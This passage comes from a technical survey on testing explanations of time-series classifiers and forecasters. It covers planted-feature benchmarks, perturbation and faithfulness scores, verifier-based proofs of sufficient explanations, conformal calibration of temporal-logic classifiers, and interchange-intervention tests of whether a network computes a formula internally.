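Averaged over networks and methods, the ground-truth score was higher for class 1, which has the taller or longer feature, in seven of the eight tasks. The perturbation score was higher for class 0 in six of the eight. For example, with waves of different heights, occlusion's explanations of ResNet had ground-truth scores of 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1. Their perturbation scores with zeros were 0.56 and 0.23. Across individual series, the two scores were at most weakly correlated, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.29 depending on the task and class.

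The reversal comes mainly from ResNet. Averaging the published results for each network separately gives the following for the six tasks with pulses, waves or trends:

| Network | Class with the higher ground-truth score | Class with the higher perturbation score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Class 1 in all six | Class 0 in all six |
| InceptionTime | Class 1 in all six | Class 1 in four, class 0 in two |

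Both networks learned from the same data, so the data alone cannot explain the reversal. ResNet may tend to predict class 1 when much of a series is missing. Its class 1 decisions would then stay the same under almost any replacement, while its class 0 decisions would change easily. Running each network on a fully replaced series would test this, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

The choice of replacement also mattered. For InceptionTime and trends of different heights, occlusion scored 0.03 for class 0 and 0.63 for class 1 when the replacement values were zeros, and 0.20 and 0.27 when they were noise.

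### Explanation, test or model?

A network should use a planted feature, but the feature's presence doesn't prove that it does. When an explanation misses the feature, the explanation, the test or the network may be at fault, and there is a published case of each.

Two of these cases come from a benchmark in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Each series has four channels of 96 steps, and the task is to forecast the next 24 steps. About half of the channels contain a planted cause that changes the forecast, such as a bump six steps long. The benchmark also contains background waves that do not affect the future. An explanation's score is the probability that it ranks a random planted point above a random other point, so random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

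Zheng and colleagues applied several explanation methods to one trained network. Occlusion scored 0.89 on the bumps, so the network evidently responds to them. TIMING, a gradient-based method, scored 0.52, and this lower score is due to a fault in the explanation. With its default settings, TIMING holds 50 random segments of at least 10 steps at their true values while it varies the rest. The series has only 384 values, so these segments cover most of it and leave little to vary.

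**The network is at fault.** In another version of the benchmark, each bump has a weaker, noisier copy elsewhere in the same channel. The copy helps to predict the future, but less well than the original, and the ground truth excludes it. IB-Forecast, the network that Zheng and colleagues designed, selects a few short patches of the series and computes its forecast from them together with each channel's level, scale and usual cycle. When they trained it with a weak penalty on the information it used, its selection scored between 0.09 and 0.36, far below chance, because it had chosen the copies. With a penalty five times as strong, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.88. The low score was a correct report of a network that relied on the wrong evidence. (The selection isn't a complete record of what matters, because IB-Forecast reads the whole series to decide which patches to select.)

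The test can penalise a correct explanation. In the length tasks by Baer and colleagues, both classes contain the same feature, which lasts 30 points in one class and 60 in the other. A network can recognise the short version by detecting that the feature has stopped. That evidence lies just after the marked region, so an explanation that correctly highlights it loses points. Baer and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with level shifts, where networks may need only the moment of change rather than the whole raised stretch.

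Zheng and colleagues found the same difficulty with planted ramps of 24 steps. The forecast depends only on how far the ramp rises, and a few of its points are enough to determine that, but the ground truth marks all 24. No method scored above 0.69.

Telling these cases apart requires more evidence about the network. One can compare several explanation methods on the same network, or alter the copy of a bump and see whether the forecast changes. The second check is a perturbation test, so planted features cannot fully replace such tests.

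### Exact explanations with low scores

Even an exact explanation can score badly. DLinear forecasts each value as a weighted sum of past values, so its weights give each past value's contribution exactly. Zheng and colleagues tested it on three real datasets by deleting the most important inputs, and then by keeping only those inputs. Each explanation could cite roughly 14 to 20 percent of the series. The score is the change in the forecast after deletion minus the change after keeping, both relative to the change from masking everything. DLinear scored 0.39 and 0.52 on two sets of transformer readings and 0.84 on weather data, while IB-Forecast scored between 0.85 and 0.95.

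The difference reflects how concentrated each model's evidence is. If each of 100 readings moves the forecast by the same amount, deleting any 20 causes a fifth of the possible change, and keeping only those 20 causes four fifths. An explanation that highlights those 20 therefore scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, although it contains no error.

IB-Forecast also has an advantage in this test. The test replaces each deleted patch with the usual seasonal pattern, as IB-Forecast does with the patches it doesn't select. Zheng and colleagues matched the replacement to each forecasting model, using either the seasonal pattern or the average of the input window. But IB-Forecast, unlike DLinear, learned to forecast with most of its input replaced in this way.

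A method can get a high score without explaining anything by highlighting the whole input. When Zheng and colleagues removed the limit on the number of patches, IB-Forecast selected all of them and scored a perfect 1.0, which they call vacuous. An interval's score is therefore hard to interpret without the interval's length.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

Results on one dataset are a poor guide to which method will do best on another. *NVExplain* compared explanations of a single forecasting model on transformer readings, exchange rates, flu cases and weather. An explanation passes for a given future time step if replacing its top-ranked past values changes the forecast by a minimum proportion. The change must also exceed the effect of replacing random or low-ranked values by a set factor. The table gives the percentage of future steps that passed:

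| Dataset | Random | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain's "semantic flow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Flu | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Attention weights did worse than random choices on two of these datasets but beat integrated gradients on weather. A second measure in the paper gives reason to doubt the weather result, because removing the values that attention ranked highest disturbed the forecast slightly less, on average, than removing the ones it ranked lowest.

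Semantic flow, the paper's proposed method, has the best or joint best pass rate on three datasets. It measures how far the model's internal representation moves each time the input window advances by one step. In the published equation, the score for the value $j$ steps back is the sum of the weighted movements over the last $j$ steps. These movements are never negative, so the score never decreases as $j$ increases. If the code follows this equation, the method ranks the past values in the same order for every series, with the oldest first.

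The paper's weather plot shows the opposite order, with recent values most important, so the code or the numbering may differ from the equation. But a running total in the other direction would also give one fixed order. A fixed order can pass the test if the forecasts depend mostly on recent values, even though it reveals nothing about a particular series. A ranking that always puts the newest value first would be a better control than random choices, which cannot detect this problem.

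### Different claims, different scores

Tests sometimes disagree because they check different claims. Shanklin and colleagues proved that common scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders. They sort eight such scores into three groups. Two groups test versions of necessity and sufficiency, and the third tests whether importance values predict how much the output changes.

They illustrate the choice with a lender that must give two reasons for refusing credit. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so the lender cites late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than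 correcting either cited factor.

The same conflict arises when two intervals trigger an alarm only in combination. A test that removes one interval at a time ranks both highly, while Shapley values divide the effect between them. An engineer who wants to stop the alarm by fixing one sensor needs the removal test, but someone dividing responsibility for the alarm may prefer Shapley values.

Shanklin and colleagues require every measure of faithfulness to use the model's score on at least one input. Overlap with a planted feature doesn't use the model's output, so by their definition it isn't a measure of faithfulness. This makes it less surprising that overlap conflicts with the score for the network's response in the synthetic experiments, since overlap only measures whether the explanation found what the researchers had planted.

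### Can scores for single points be faithful?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that standard importance scores cannot faithfully describe how a forecasting network works overall. Such methods give each time point one number, and the paper's objection is that they confuse direct influence with influence that passes through other points. It sets two conditions for a faithful score:

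- Two networks that give the same outputs on all realistic series must get the same scores.
- A point must score 0 if it makes no difference to the output once all the other points are known.

The paper tests existing methods on two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, using three simple networks:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the data follow $x_2 = \delta x_1$ plus noise. For $f_3$ there is no noise, so the term in brackets is always 0 and $f_3$ gives the same outputs as $f_1$. The score for $x_1$ should therefore be positive for $f_2$ and 0 for the other two:

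| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These results show weaknesses in particular methods, but they don't support the general claim. According to the paper's proof sketch, SHAP gives $x_1$ a nonzero score for $f_1$, but in the paper's own experiment, KernelSHAP gives it a score of 0.00. Dynamask, which also assigns one number to each point, gets all three cases right, though only barely for $f_2$.

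A score that meets both conditions is also easy to define. Hold every other point fixed, let point $i$ vary as it does in real data, and measure how much the output varies on average:

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X_{-i}\big)\big]$$

Here $X_{-i}$ is all points except $i$. If $\gamma$, $\delta$ and the variances of $x_1$ and the noise all equal 1, the scores for $x_1$ are 0, 0.5 and 0, as required. One number per point is therefore enough to record which points directly influence an output. The paper's abstract acknowledges that the scalar format is not the main problem, but a later section attributes the failure to that format.

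Under the second condition, inputs that duplicate each other can score 0 even though the forecast depends on them. Without noise, $x_1$ determines $x_2$ exactly, so $x_2$ also makes no difference once $x_1$ is known, and both score 0. Neighbouring points in a smooth series are close to duplicates. If two of them each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, knowing one leaves the other with a variance of only 0.02. Scoring a whole interval in the same way, with everything outside it held fixed, reduces the problem.

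A better argument against relying on scores alone is that they don't show how points combine. Suppose two readings are independent and each is high half the time. One network outputs 1 if either reading is high, and another outputs 1 only if both are. $V_i$ is 0.125 for each reading in both networks, so we can't tell from the scores whether a network computes "or" or "and". We can tell from a formula if it is faithful to the network.

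### What a favourable score supports

A favourable score is evidence only about how one network responds to one kind of change. On FordA, for example, setting the points that occlusion ranked highest to zero lowered InceptionTime's score for one class much more than setting the lowest-ranked points to zero. For the other class, the test provides no evidence for the explanation and only weak evidence against it. An unfavourable score counts against an explanation only if the replacement can change the network's decision for that class, which a tester can check by replacing the whole series.

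To support the stronger claim that the network relies on the highlighted interval, a test should show that the effect of altering that interval persists with several realistic replacements, including some that favour a different class. The effect should also be larger than that of altering other intervals of the same length, including the one that a fixed rule such as "the most recent values" would choose.

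Even then, the score doesn't show that the interval contains the evidence the network should use. If a network relies on the noisy copy of a bump, an explanation that highlights the copy should get a favourable score. An auditor needs this result because it reveals what is wrong with the network.

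## Can a formula or interval be proved sufficient for the decision?

A formula or interval can be proved sufficient for the decision, at least for small networks. Unlike a perturbation test, a proof covers every allowed replacement value. For a single NSTSC neuron, the proof is simple arithmetic. For an ordinary network, it requires a verifier, a program that either proves that a network has a certain property on every input in a given set or finds an input for which the property fails. Researchers have used verifiers to explain image classifiers, but apparently not time-series classifiers yet.

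A set of inputs $S$ is provably sufficient if holding those inputs at their observed values fixes the decision for every allowed value of the rest:

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{C}(x,S)$$

Here $f$ gives the network's class, and $\mathcal{C}(x,S)$ contains every allowed series that matches $x$ on $S$. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) calls this the completion set and notes that checking the condition is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in the worst case. The whole series is always sufficient, so what matters is how much of it one can leave out.

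### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, shrink the set as follows:

1. Fix every input at its observed value.
2. Free one input and ask the verifier whether the decision can now change.
3. If it can't, leave that input free. If it can, fix the input again permanently.
4. Do the same for each of the other inputs.

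The remaining set is minimal, meaning that freeing any one of its inputs could change the decision. A single pass is enough because if freeing an input could change the decision while most of the others were fixed, it still could later, when fewer are fixed.

A series of 500 points therefore needs 500 queries. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reports average query times of 0.25 seconds for a slightly reduced digit classifier and 15.7 seconds for a slightly reduced traffic-sign classifier. At those speeds, 500 queries would take about two minutes for the digit classifier and more than two hours for the traffic-sign classifier.

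A binary search can reduce queries by freeing stretches of consecutive points together. Finding the next point that has to stay fixed among 500 takes at most nine queries, so an explanation with five points would need around 50. For an explanation with hundreds of points, the search could take more queries than the simple algorithm.

Checking each point separately and then freeing all those that pass doesn't work. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues point out in *FAME* (2026) that two inputs can each be irrelevant alone but critical together, like the two neighbouring intervals on a plateau in the earlier example.

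The order of deletion determines which minimal set the algorithm finds. Suppose a network outputs "alarm" if minute 3 reaches 5, or if minutes 1 and 4 both reach 4. The series 2, 5, 3.5, 6, 4, numbered from minute 0, meets both conditions. If the algorithm goes through the minutes in order, it ends with minute 3 alone. If it tries minute 3 first, it can free that minute because minutes 1 and 4 still guarantee the alarm, and it ends with those two. Both sets are minimal, but only the set with one minute is the smallest possible. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, the number of queries needed to find a smallest set can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

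### A proof by hand for NSTSC

With $\beta = 1$, NSTSC's "always" neuron outputs the weighted mean of its truth degrees and indicates satisfaction at 0.5 or above. No truth degree can fall below 0, so whatever happens outside $S$, the output is at least

$$\sum_{k \in S} \bar w_k\, p_k$$

If this sum is 0.5 or more, $S$ is sufficient for "satisfied". Suppose an interval has 0.96 of the weight, every value inside it exceeds the threshold by the same margin, and the values outside can be anything:

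| Margin inside the interval | Truth degree | Is the value above the threshold throughout? | Worst-case output | Is the interval sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | Yes | 0.96 × 0.731 = 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.5125 | Yes | 0.96 × 0.5125 = 0.49 | No |

The crisp rule "the value stays above the threshold throughout the interval" is true in both rows, but it guarantees the network's answer only in the first. The interval becomes sufficient at a margin of about 0.083, where the truth degree reaches 0.5/0.96, or 0.521. For other values of $\beta$, the sum must reach $1.5 - \beta$.

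The smallest sufficient set is also easy to find for this neuron. One sorts the points by their contributions $\bar w_k p_k$ and adds the contributions from the largest down until the sum reaches 0.5. In the BeetleFly formula, point 479 is sufficient alone when its margin is 1. The other points have a total weight of 0.176, so no set without point 479 can be sufficient. The published interval, 477 to 481, is therefore sufficient when every margin in it is 1, but four of its five points are unnecessary.

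A proof for one neuron doesn't cover the whole formula. The BeetleFly formula combines the raw values, the derivative and the frequencies, with a weight of 0.693 on the raw values. If the raw part is guaranteed to reach only 0.70, it contributes 0.693 × 0.70 = 0.49 to the total, just short of the cut-off. Fixing the points that determine the derivative at 228 and 229 adds about 0.14, because the derivative has a weight of 0.289 and a truth degree close to 0.5. The guaranteed total is then about 0.63, which is sufficient. Proving the class itself requires repeating this for every node on the series' path through the decision tree.

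wSTL-NN has no comparable lower limit, because a large enough failure at any free point makes the output negative. The only sufficient set for "satisfied" is then every point with a positive weight. For "violated", a single failing minute is sufficient in plain logic, but not always in the network. In the office formula, if minute 10 is dark and the light reads 260 at the other fifteen minutes, the output is about +0.02, or "occupied". Minute 10 has the largest weight, so no single dark minute is sufficient for "vacant".

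### Explanation sizes and running times

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They rewrote each network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which on/off variables represent whether each neuron is active. On twelve datasets with 9 to 32 inputs, computing a minimal explanation took less than a second on average, and the explanations contained an average of 60.5 percent of the inputs.

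The smallest explanations were not much shorter than minimal ones. The program found smallest explanations for nine of the twelve datasets within the half-hour allowed for each. On those nine, they contained 53 percent of the inputs on average, compared with 58 percent for minimal explanations.

Images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels, were much harder. A minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average and contained 64 percent of the pixels, and the program found no smallest explanation within an hour. When it removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it kept the bottom of the image. Deleting the points of a time series from first to last would probably favour late points too, so an explanation that cites the end of a series may partly reflect the order of deletion.

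In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) extended the method to networks that act over many steps. These networks are closer to time-series classifiers, although they choose an action at every step instead of one class for the whole sequence. An explanation fixes some inputs at each step and guarantees the entire sequence of actions. Input values must follow the system's transition rules. For example, if an input can't change between two steps, fixing it at the first also fixes it at the second.

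One approach joins copies of the network, one for each step, and verifies them together. A faster approach starts with every input fixed and frees inputs one step at a time. While all later steps remain fixed, the current action has to change before any later one can, so each query needs only one copy of the network. The researchers tested these methods on an agent that moves through a grid, with eight inputs per step and up to 14 steps:

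| Method | Average time | Average number of fixed inputs | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps together, minimal | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Each step separately, ignoring transitions | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| One step at a time with transitions, minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest possible | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The averages include only the cases that each method solved. Even so, the difference between 18 and 7 suggests that a minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. Using the transition rules also roughly halved the size of the explanations compared with treating each step separately.

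*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up verification by merging neurons that behave alike. The merged network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so a set sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. If the check finds a counterexample, the program tests it on the original network. If the original keeps its decision there, the counterexample came from the merging, and the program splits some of the merged neurons and checks again.

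The table compares this with deletion on the full network. The explanation sizes are those reached when the researchers stopped both methods after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively:

| Images | Pixels | Time to finish: full network | Time to finish: merged | Size when stopped: full network | Size when stopped: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 784 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
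| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The digit classifier had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, so it was much larger than the 2018 networks. However, the free pixels could change by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for objects, where pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. The proofs therefore cover faint noise in the free pixels but not their replacement with arbitrary values.

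The same experiments give a reason to verify explanations found by sampling. The pixels outside each explanation could change only slightly, yet Anchors, a rule-finding method that PHAR can also use, gave sufficient explanations for only 25 percent of the digits, 17 percent of the traffic signs and 3 percent of the objects. SIS, another sampling method, did no better on any of the three.

Newer methods mostly stop guaranteeing the smallest explanation so that they can handle larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that optimal explanations are feasible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. Boumazouza and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the combined effect of many inputs, and let all of them vary at once if the decision would stay the same even at that limit. They produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a much deeper kind of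 image classifier. Because the limit can overestimate the effect, the explanations are sufficient but can contain more pixels than necessary.

### Few proofs for time-series networks

No work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to prove that an explanation of a time-series classifier is sufficient. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) provides one component of such a proof, verification for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step. But finding a minimal explanation requires many verification queries, and proving that small changes leave a decision intact answers only one.

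Work on time-series explanations uses "sufficient" in weaker senses. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which presents a method called TimePNS, evaluates sufficiency by keeping the top-ranked values and measuring how well the network's prediction is preserved. This is a perturbation test that fills in the remaining values in only one way. Ferfoglia and colleagues describe STELLE's formula for a class as a "sufficient logical condition" for membership, but their algorithm chooses the formula to cover training series, without proving anything about the network.

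### Explaining a formula's verdict

The closest work on temporal logic, *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026), explains formulas, not networks. Its logic is similar to STL but describes events instead of measurements, and each event either happens or doesn't at each step of a finite sequence. In the paper's example, a delivery robot has to serve every request eventually and charge immediately after every low-battery warning. A warning at the last step is sufficient by itself for a violation, because there is no next step in which to charge.

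Any such formula is also a classifier whose inputs record whether each event happens at each step and whose output is "satisfied" or "violated". Fionda and colleagues define explanations by which events in the sequence stay fixed, and prove that these are exactly the minimal sufficient explanations of that classifier. They prove the same for contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of observations whose values could be changed to reverse the verdict. Every minimal sufficient explanation shares at least one observation with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise one could reverse the verdict without changing any fixed observation.

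They tested their program on 3,422 sequences from six logs of real processes, including the treatment of sepsis. It found a sufficient explanation in 0.09 seconds on average, and listed all explanations within ten seconds for about 31 percent of the sequences. In the log with the highest counts, the median was 177 minimal sufficient explanations per sequence, typically with about six observations each, so reporting only one of them is a largely arbitrary choice.

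The classifier in the theorem is the formula itself, so none of this involves a neural network. Values that are sufficient for the formula may not be sufficient for the network, as the hand-worked NSTSC case shows. For the formula "the value stays above the threshold throughout the interval", the values in the interval are sufficient by definition, whether their truth degree is 0.731 or 0.5125, but for the neuron they are sufficient only at 0.731.

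A proof about a formula therefore holds for a network only if the two agree on every allowed completion, so agreement on recorded series is not enough. A soundness guarantee like TLINet's applies to all inputs, so it would be enough for the sign of a single formula, except for series exactly on the boundary.

Converting measurements into events can also create impossible cases. "Above 3" and "above 5" at the same minute would become separate events, and a program that varies them independently would consider a value above 5 but not above 3. It might then fix extra observations just to exclude that case.

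### Does "every allowed value" allow too much?

Impossible or unrealistic series also affect proofs about networks. If every minute the explanation leaves free can take any value, the proof has to cover an office where the light jumps between 0 and 800 from one minute to the next. The explanation then includes points only to rule out series that no sensor would record. This is the main objection to provable sufficiency. Unrealistic inputs also affect perturbation tests, but they are a more serious problem for a proof because a single strange series is enough to invalidate it.

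Restricting the values allowed outside an interval can make the interval sufficient. In the NSTSC example with a truth degree of 0.5125, the interval was not sufficient when the outside values could be anything. If those values never fall more than 1 below the threshold, their truth degrees are at least 0.269, and the worst case rises to 0.492 + 0.04 × 0.269 = 0.503, which makes the interval sufficient.

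The limits can greatly change the explanation. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, widening the permitted change in each free pixel from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation of a digit from 59 pixels to 219, so an explanation means little without its limit. For time series, a natural restriction would be a maximum change from one point to the next, similar to the transition rules for the grid agent. The proof would then not cover sudden sensor faults, which may be the cases an engineer worries about.

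Sufficiency can also require a high probability instead of certainty. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) defines a set of fixed inputs as sufficient if the class stays the same with probability $\delta$ when the free inputs are drawn from a distribution that depends on the fixed ones. Realistic series then count for more than unrealistic ones. Sampling values for the free inputs gives an estimate of this probability without a verifier. But this tests sufficiency only under the chosen distribution, so the guarantee is unreliable if that distribution models the data poorly.

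Realistic completions can also hide which inputs the network uses, as realistic replacements can in a perturbation test. If light and carbon dioxide rise and fall together in every completion, fixing the light also fixes the carbon dioxide, so the light counts as sufficient even for the office network that uses only carbon dioxide.

Realistic completions therefore give shorter explanations that are good enough for predicting decisions in familiar conditions. But finding out which sensor the network uses requires testing combinations of sensor readings that have never occurred in the office.

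### What conformal calibration guarantees instead

Conformal calibration gives STL classifiers a guarantee about the true class by using a separate set of labelled series to decide how many classes to list for each new series. Wang and colleagues apply it to their network's measure of how far a series departs from each class's requirements. They calculate these departures for the calibration series of each class and set a threshold high enough to include most of them. With 100 calibration series and a target of 90 percent, the threshold is the 91st smallest departure.

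For a new series, the classifier lists every class whose departure is within its threshold. For each true class, the list contains that class with at least 90 percent probability, provided that the new series and the calibration series of that class are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

In one synthetic class, the lists contained the true class for 46 percent of the series with a single threshold shared by all classes, and for 87 percent with a separate threshold for each class. For the robot arm, separate thresholds raised the lowest figure for any class from 75 to 87 percent, while the average list grew from 1.13 to 1.25 classes. Figures slightly below 90 percent don't contradict the guarantee, which is an average over possible calibration sets.

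As Wang and colleagues state, the guarantee covers whether the true class is included, not whether the formula is satisfied. It also doesn't identify which measurements determine the network's decision, so it can't replace a proof of sufficiency.

The list gives information about the formulas only when a class's threshold is 0. The classifier then lists that class only if the series departs from none of the class's requirements, which means the series satisfies the class's own formula and violates all the others, or lies exactly on a boundary. The robot arm's "rotate" class probably has a higher threshold, because the classifier listed "rotate" for that class's test series, all of which violated its formula.

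## Does matching the outputs show that the network computes the formula internally?

Matching the outputs does not show that the network computes the formula internally, because two networks can agree on every possible series and still reach their outputs by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's internal activity. Agreement rates, perturbation tests and proofs of sufficiency use only inputs and outputs, so none of them can show that the steps match.

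### Two networks for one formula

Take a formula with two clauses, which outputs "alarm" if a series reaches 5 at minute 0 or 1 and stays at 3 or above from minute 2 to minute 4:

$$\Diamond_{[0,1]}(x \ge 5) \wedge \Box_{[2,4]}(x \ge 3)$$

The first network has one unit for each clause. Unit $P$ is 1 if the series has the early peak, unit $S$ is 1 if the series stays steady afterwards, and the network outputs "alarm" if both are 1.

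The second network has no unit for the peak clause. Unit $Q_0$ is 1 if minute 0 reaches 5 and the series then stays steady. Unit $Q_1$ is 1 if minute 1 reaches 5 and the series then stays steady. The network outputs "alarm" if either unit is 1. The two networks agree on every series, because "(a or b) and c" is equivalent to "(a and c) or (b and c)".

Someone who only wants to predict alarms can use the formula for either network, but the difference matters for repairs. Suppose the sensor is unreliable at minute 4, and an engineer wants the network to ignore that reading. In the first network, changing $S$ is enough. The second network computes the steady condition twice, so changing only $Q_0$ produces a network that outputs "alarm" for 6, 2, 4, 4, 1 but not for 2, 6, 4, 4, 1.

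Retraining can have the same effect. If every new training series with a harmless dip at minute 4 has its peak at minute 0, the first network can learn to ignore the dip by changing $S$, which also applies to peaks at minute 1. The second network could learn the same examples by changing $Q_0$ alone, and someone who had only the original formula could not predict that it would still miss alarms after a peak at minute 1.

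### The interchange intervention

Researchers test internal steps by copying activity from one run of a network into another, which they call an interchange intervention. It belongs to the theory of causal abstraction, which asks whether a simple model and a network respond alike when someone changes corresponding parts of both. For the peak clause, the test works as follows:

1. Choose the part of the network that supposedly represents the clause. This pairing is the alignment.
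2. Choose a "base" series and a "source" series.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activity of the aligned part.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace that part's activity with the recorded activity.
5. Evaluate the formula on the base, but give the peak clause the truth value it has on the source.
6. Check whether the network and the formula give the same answer.

The most useful pairs are those for which the formula predicts an output that neither series produces by itself:

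| Series | Early peak? | Steady afterwards? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | No | Yes | No alarm |
| Source: 6, 2, 4, 1, 4 | Yes | No | No alarm |
| Formula's prediction after the exchange | Yes | Yes | Alarm |

In the first network, copying $P$ from the source changes the base's $P$ from 0 to 1. $S$ is already 1 for the base, so the network outputs "alarm", as predicted. In the second network, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are 0 for both series, so copying them changes nothing and the prediction fails. No other alignment within that pair of units would work, because both are 0 whenever the series is unsteady, whether or not it has a peak.

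The alignment must also refer to something beyond the raw input. Copying the readings at minutes 0 and 1 from the source would produce the predicted alarm in both networks, but this only tests the output again, on the new series 6, 2, 4, 4, 4.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires the match to hold for every pair of base and source. In practice researchers sample pairs and report the share that match, the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes as a graded measure of abstraction. If $N$ is the network, $F$ the formula, $u$ the aligned part and $c$ the clause, the accuracy over a set of pairs $\mathcal{P}$ is

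$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{1}\{N(b;\,u \leftarrow u(s)) = F(b;\,c \leftarrow c(s))\}$$

This number should be compared with a baseline. If each clause is true for half the series, independently of the other, the formula predicts "no alarm" for three quarters of the pairs. Wrongly aligning the peak clause with $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ therefore still gives an accuracy of 75 percent, the same score as a network that always outputs "no alarm". According to *PLOT* (2026), even a high accuracy supports the alignment only on the tested pairs and doesn't establish an exact correspondence.

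### Networks with a built-in alignment

Networks built from logical operators have this alignment by design, since each subformula has its own neuron. Copying a neuron's value from one input to another in NSTSC or wSTL-NN must therefore have the effect that the full weighted formula predicts. The crisp reading still needs testing, because a strong part of an NSTSC "and" can make up for a false one. If both parts are false for the base input, copying in a high truth degree for one of them can make the neuron output "satisfied", where the plain sentence predicts a violation. Such exchanges would measure how often each "and" or "always" in a trained network matches the word's ordinary meaning.

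An exchange could detect concept leakage in STELLE. Two series can satisfy a formula with the same robustness but have different kernel values, as in the earlier example with two time points. One could copy each value in turn into the network's run on a third series. If the predicted class depended on which value was copied, the network would be using information that the formula doesn't express.

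Developers can also train a network towards an alignment. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* does this with interchange interventions during training. Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2025), in *Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework*, encourage some components of a forecasting network to resemble predefined concepts and leave the others free. Resemblance alone doesn't show that the forecast depends on those concepts, so a network trained this way still needs an intervention test.

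### Internal studies of time-series networks

No published study seems to have used interchange interventions to test a temporal-logic formula in an ordinary time-series network. The closest experiment is by Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*. They trained a transformer, a type of network built around attention heads, to recognise which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel. It had three layers with eight heads each and classified 97.57 percent of test recordings correctly.

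They then took a misclassified recording and copied in activity from a correctly classified recording of the same speaker. They did this for two pairs of recordings and measured the change in the probability of the true speaker, which started at 0.11 in the first pair and 0.18 in the second:

| Activity copied | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All heads in layer 0 | +0.89 | +0.67 |
| All heads in layer 1 | +0.87 | +0.41 |
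| All heads in layer 2 | +0.82 | +0.55 |
| Head 6 in layer 0 | +0.68 | +0.15 |
| Head 3 in layer 0 | +0.26 | +0.19 |

The first layer (layer 0) mattered most in both pairs, but the most influential head differed. The effects of copying parts separately also don't sum to the effect of copying them together. In the first pair, the separate effects of the eight heads in layer 0 sum to 3.40, but copying all eight together raised the probability by 0.89. The effects of head 6's 25 time steps sum to 0.43, less than the 0.68 for the whole head. Copying the five most influential combinations of head and time step raised the true speaker's probability to 0.54, but adding the sixth lowered it to 0.48.

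These results show which layers and time steps influence the answer, but not what the network computes. Copying a whole layer transfers much of the information the network has extracted from the correctly classified recording, so a switch to the right answer is unsurprising. A formula would allow a stricter test because it would also predict which exchanges should leave the answer wrong. Many of the most influential time steps were near the end of the recording, and some of these may contain no speech because Kalnāre and colleagues padded short recordings with zeros.

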